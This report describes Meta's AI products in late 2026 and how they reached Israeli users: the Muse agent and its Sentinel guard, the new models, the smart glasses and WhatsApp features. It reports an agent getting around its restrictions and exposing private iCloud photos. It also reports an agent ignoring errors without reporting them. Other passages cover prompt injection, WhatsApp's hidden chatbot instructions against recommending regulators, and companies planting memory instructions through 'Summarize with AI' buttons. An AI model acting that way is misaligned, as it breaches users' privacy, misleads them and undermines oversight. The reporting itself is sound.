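Meta released several AI products in the second half of 2026, but few clearly changed the assistant that Israelis had received in June. The best known, an agent called Muse, came out only in the United States. The main development in Israel was that Meta's smart glasses officially went on sale.

### What happened to the problems reported in July

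Only one of the problems from July has a documented fix. The assistant was missing from WhatsApp Web until Meta began releasing an update in late July. The update had presumably reached most users by December, though nobody appears to have confirmed this.

There is no sign that Meta added the assistant to Instagram or Facebook in Israel. Meta also does not appear to have stopped using conversations with Meta AI to choose the advertisements people see, so the objection to that practice still applied.

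It is impossible to tell whether the answers improved. No Israeli outlet appears to have repeated the Globes test, and Meta does not appear to have published release notes about Hebrew.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, a new version of the assistant's underlying model, on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta said it was significantly better at coding and agentic work, the two weaknesses the company had admitted in April. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, called it "very competitive with frontier models". But better coding does little for someone in Haifa asking which pharmacy is open, and it is unclear whether or when WhatsApp users in Israel got this version.

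### The Muse agent

On 8 September Meta launched Muse, an agent that carries out tasks in other apps and on websites. It runs on the Muse Spark model but is a separate product from Meta AI.

Suppose Maya, who lives in Boston, needs to fly to Tel Aviv for her brother's wedding. Meta AI can suggest when to fly and help her write to her brother. The Muse agent can check her calendar, open a browser, compare flights and fill in the passenger form. If she approves, it can also pay for the ticket and email her brother the arrival time.

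Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud with its own browser, so the agent can keep working after Maya closes the app. If she thinks the fares are too high, it can watch them and message her when they change. She can write to it in the Muse app or WhatsApp.

#### What permission it needs

Maya chooses which apps the agent may connect to and what it may do in each. She can let it read her email but not send any, and she can change or withdraw that access later. Even when it has permission to send email, the agent is supposed to check with her before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something.

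A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. Muse's actions are supposed to reach the internet only with Sentinel's approval. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Sentinel distinguishes reading from writing, sets time limits on permissions, and lets low-risk tasks proceed without asking the user.

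When Maya approves the ticket, the payment company Stripe can create a card number that works only once, so the airline never receives her real card number. Meta says the agent can use her stored passwords without seeing them. The agent also keeps a record of what it has done and plans to do, which would help Maya work out what happened if it booked the wrong week.

Sentinel is a sensible precaution against prompt injection. If a travel site hid an instruction to forward Maya's emails, the attack would have to get past both Sentinel and the agent. But Sentinel can make mistakes too, and asking Maya for approval helps only if she reads the request. People who see many such requests tend to approve them out of habit.

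#### Faults before and after the launch

Meta had delayed the agent in April to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work had allowed the company to "hit the minimum bar we needed to", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent*.

Meta's employees were still reporting mixed results in the week of the launch. One had found the agent so useful for arranging travel that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Another asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, but it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without reporting them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, kept getting logged out.

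In the most worrying report, an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party got around its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. These reports are individual anecdotes from testers, whose job is to find faults, so they do not show how often the agent fails. But the photo incident shows that an agent can break its limits while carrying out an innocent request, with no attacker involved.

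Other companies can also limit what the agent does. Dina (2026) reports in *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent* that Amazon blocked the agent two weeks after the launch, and that Meta patched a flaw in its Mac app at about the same time. The block made the agent less useful for shopping, because Amazon is one of the largest shops.

#### Downloads and doubts about revenue

The agent quickly became the most downloaded app on iPhones, and Meta's shares rose 11% in a day. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that the Muse app passed 10 million American downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps had done, according to estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower.

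Sensor Tower also estimated that only 30% of the app's American users were still using it after seven days. If that rate applied to everyone who downloaded it, about three million people would have stayed for a week. Meta also promoted the app heavily, and Muse accounted for an estimated 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. The downloads therefore partly reflect the promotion and are weaker evidence of lasting demand than the retention rate.

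Gilad's *מטא מציגה עוזר אישי. האם הוא שווה את הזינוק במניה?* (Globes, 2026) reported that experts thought the agent's financial model was still unclear and that significant revenue might be a long way off. A basic version is free, and heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month. Meta shows no advertising in the product. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that subscriptions helped cover Meta's computing costs, while the company was only exploring ways to earn money from purchases.

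A calculation supports the experts' caution. If all 10.2 million people who downloaded the app paid $20 a month, Meta would receive about $2.4 billion a year. The real income was probably far lower, because most people use free apps without paying. Meta expected to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that infrastructure also serves the rest of Meta's business and the agent had just launched in one country.

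#### Why it is easy to confuse with Meta AI

Globes called Meta AI a "personal assistant" in its June and July headlines, then used the same Hebrew phrase for the Muse agent in September. A reader of all three could easily think they described one product. Meta adds to the confusion by giving the agent and the model similar names and offering both the agent and Meta AI in WhatsApp.

| | Meta AI | Muse agent |
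|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Answers questions and makes images | Carries out tasks in other apps and on websites |
| Where people use it | WhatsApp, the Meta AI app, meta.ai | WhatsApp, the Muse app, muse.ai |
| Israel | Available since 30 June 2026 | Not included in the September launch |
| Hebrew | Yes | Not announced at launch |
| Price | Free | Free, with plans at $20 and $100 a month |
| Use of conversations for advertising | Yes, except on some sensitive subjects | No, according to Meta |
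| Use of conversations for training | Meta's policy allows it | Users can opt out |

Meta promises more privacy for the agent than for the simpler assistant it gave Israelis. Constantin points out that the advertising promise is only a policy for now, because Meta's systems could still read the information. The confidential version Meta planned to add later in 2026 would make the promise much easier to trust, because only the user would hold the encryption key.

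*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the agent was available only to people aged 18 or over in the United States. Meta's announcement mentions neither Israel nor Hebrew, and the company does not appear to have released the agent in Israel by early December. Maya's brother in Tel Aviv therefore could not officially use it, even though he had Meta AI in the same version of WhatsApp.

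### Two new models in October

On 13 October Walla's *צוקרברג חוזר למרוץ* (2026) reported that Meta had introduced two models to compete with ChatGPT. According to Walla's summary, the models have continuing memory and can carry out complex tasks, but the summary does not name them or give any test results.

A language model does not normally retain information from one conversation to the next. Assistants with memory usually save facts about the user and add the relevant ones to the model's input. If someone mentions a peanut allergy in October, the assistant can then leave peanuts out of a recipe in December.

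Meta AI could already save such details, so the new models probably extended an existing feature. More memory can cause problems. The assistant may keep an old address or a diet the user has abandoned, or bring up a fact the user would rather leave out of the current conversation. It also has to save facts correctly, including those from conversations in Hebrew.

Complex tasks are difficult because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has only about a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step job without a mistake. A good model can correct some of its errors, which improves those odds. A company's claim that a model handles complex tasks therefore means little without scores for how often it finishes them.

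Walla's report raised the question of when the models would arrive in Israel, so they were evidently not available there that day. The summary gives no date. It also does not specify whether Meta intended the models for Meta AI, the Muse agent or both, so it is too early to count them as an improvement to the Israeli assistant.

### Smart glasses on sale in Israel

Meta's smart glasses went on official sale in Israel on 20 October, with prices starting at 1,590 shekels. NEWSru.co.il's *В Израиле началась официальная продажа "умных" очков Meta* (2026) reports that the range includes the third generation of Ray-Ban Meta and two sports models from Oakley. Some Israelis had owned the glasses before then, and Kahan had recommended the assistant to them in June.

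The Ray-Ban glasses have a 12-megapixel camera, open-ear speakers, a battery that lasts up to nine hours and a button that activates the AI assistant. Wearers can take pictures, listen to music and answer phone calls. Some frames accept prescription lenses. The Oakley Vanguard has a wide-angle camera in the middle of the frame and connects to the fitness apps Garmin and Strava.

#### Whether the assistant speaks Hebrew on the glasses

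Meta advertises spoken answers to questions and live translation of conversations, but NEWSru.co.il notes that both depend on the country and the language, and does not mention Hebrew. Kahan's launch-day headline, which translates as "On WhatsApp and on the glasses", suggests that the assistant worked with the glasses in some form, but does not show that an Israeli could ask a question aloud in Hebrew and hear a Hebrew answer.

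Spoken Hebrew requires two systems besides the model that writes answers in WhatsApp. One recognises the wearer's words, often over street noise, and the other reads the answer aloud. Reading aloud is harder in Hebrew because the system has to supply the unwritten vowels. If it reads ספר as *sapar* ("barber") instead of *sefer* ("book"), a correct answer could sound like nonsense.

Translation adds another difficulty because the glasses have to handle both languages. They may translate a tourist's English perfectly but fail on the Israeli's Hebrew reply. Anyone buying the glasses mainly for these features would benefit from trying them in Hebrew first. The camera, music and calls are a safer reason to buy because they do not depend on how well the assistant handles Hebrew.

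#### A recording fault

A week before the Israeli release, users reported that the glasses had recorded conversations without a clear command and saved transcripts of them. Meta confirmed the fault and said it had fixed it. There is no indication that this happened to anyone in Israel.

The fault affected people who had never agreed to use Meta's products. A light on the frame shows when the camera is filming, but NEWSru.co.il notes that people nearby may not notice it. They would be even less likely to notice a recording that the wearer did not know about.

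### Separate Meta AI chats in WhatsApp

In November, WhatsApp began testing a way to keep several Meta AI conversations in the main chat list. Langerman (2026) reported the trial on 4 November in *וואטסאפ מציגה שיחות עם Meta AI ישירות מרשימת הצ'אטים*, an article for the Israeli technology site Gadgety. The feature appeared in version 2.26.44.6 of the Android beta, an early release for volunteer testers.

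Previously, users could separate subjects only inside the single Meta AI window, and had to open a menu to move between them. In the trial, someone planning a holiday and studying for an exam can have a chat for each, with its own name and picture. These chats appear alongside conversations with friends. A Meta AI logo on the picture helps distinguish them from chats with real people, and an "AI" filter shows only the chats with the assistant.

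Each chat keeps its own context, so what the user writes in one should not affect answers in another. For example, if someone asks for a cheap hotel in a chat about a holiday, the assistant is less likely to assume they also want the cheapest textbook. It is unclear how this works with details the assistant has saved to its general memory.

Separate chats are mainly a convenience. Nothing in the report suggests that they improve privacy or accuracy. Some people may dislike having several Meta AI entries in their chat list, since people had already complained about a single button.

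Only some beta testers had the feature on 4 November, and more were due to receive it over the following weeks. WhatsApp had not announced a date for everyone else. Langerman did not say whether any of the testers were in Israel or whether the feature worked in Hebrew.

### Hidden instructions in WhatsApp's help pages

In October, Dan Saltman, the founder of Redact, found that WhatsApp's help pages contained instructions meant only for an AI to read. Redact sells software for deleting large amounts of social media content, so it has a commercial interest in stories about how hard it is to leave a service. However, InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that WIRED journalists confirmed the text in archived copies of the pages.

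*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) reports that Redact found the first notes on 8 October, then read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Most were harmless, such as a note explaining that refunds for WhatsApp Plus go through the app store (Cornelißen, 2026, *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*).

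Two notes were more serious. One concerned people who wanted to delete their account but had lost their phone or number. WhatsApp allows deletion only from inside the app on the user's main phone, so these people had to wait for WhatsApp to remove the account automatically, which could take 120 days without use, or 365 days in the United States. The note instructed the AI to explain the wait and included the line "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority."

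The other applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action. The AI was not to discuss privacy laws, even if the user brought them up, and was to recommend a qualified legal professional. The examples in the note were the European Union's GDPR, Brazil's LGPD and California's CCPA.

#### WhatsApp's explanation

WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its customer support chatbot and had appeared on the public pages because of a bug. It said it wanted the chatbot to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". The notes were still on the pages on 15 October, but WhatsApp had removed them by early on 18 October.

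The bug may explain how the text became public, but not why WhatsApp wrote it. It makes sense to stop a support chatbot from interpreting the law, since it could easily get a user's rights wrong. But telling someone that a regulator exists is not legal advice in any ordinary sense, and Saltman notes that WhatsApp's European privacy policy tells users they can complain to one.

#### Whether it affected Israelis

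The hidden notes were for WhatsApp's support chatbot, which is separate from the assistant that Israelis use for recipes and pictures. Nothing links the notes to the launch of Meta AI in Israel. They do not mention Israel or its privacy law, and there is no evidence that Meta AI gave an Israeli a worse answer because of them.

The support chatbot may have followed the same rule when an Israeli asked for help, because the words "any regulator" have no geographical limit. Langerman (2026) notes in *הוראות סמויות בעמודי וואטסאפ חושפות כמה קל להטות את ה-AI*, a Gadgety article about the findings, that it is unknown whether help pages in other languages contained similar instructions. WhatsApp's server also sent the hidden text to Google's and Bing's web crawlers, but nobody tested whether an outside assistant followed it.

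#### Similar attempts by other companies

Langerman compares the case with research Microsoft published in February 2026. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health care, finance and legal services. These companies were trying to influence other companies' assistants, whereas WhatsApp had written its notes for its own chatbot.

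The companies put the instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. A visitor who clicked one expected a summary, but the button also asked the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source or recommend it first. If the assistant saved that request in its memory, it could affect a later, unrelated conversation. Someone who had an assistant summarise a clinic's page in March might get a biased recommendation for a doctor in June.

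Microsoft said it had added protections to its assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour. Langerman reports no results for Meta AI, so the research is not evidence of a fault in the Israeli service. He advises people with questions about legal rights or deleting data to read the original page as well as the AI's summary, which is useful advice with any assistant.
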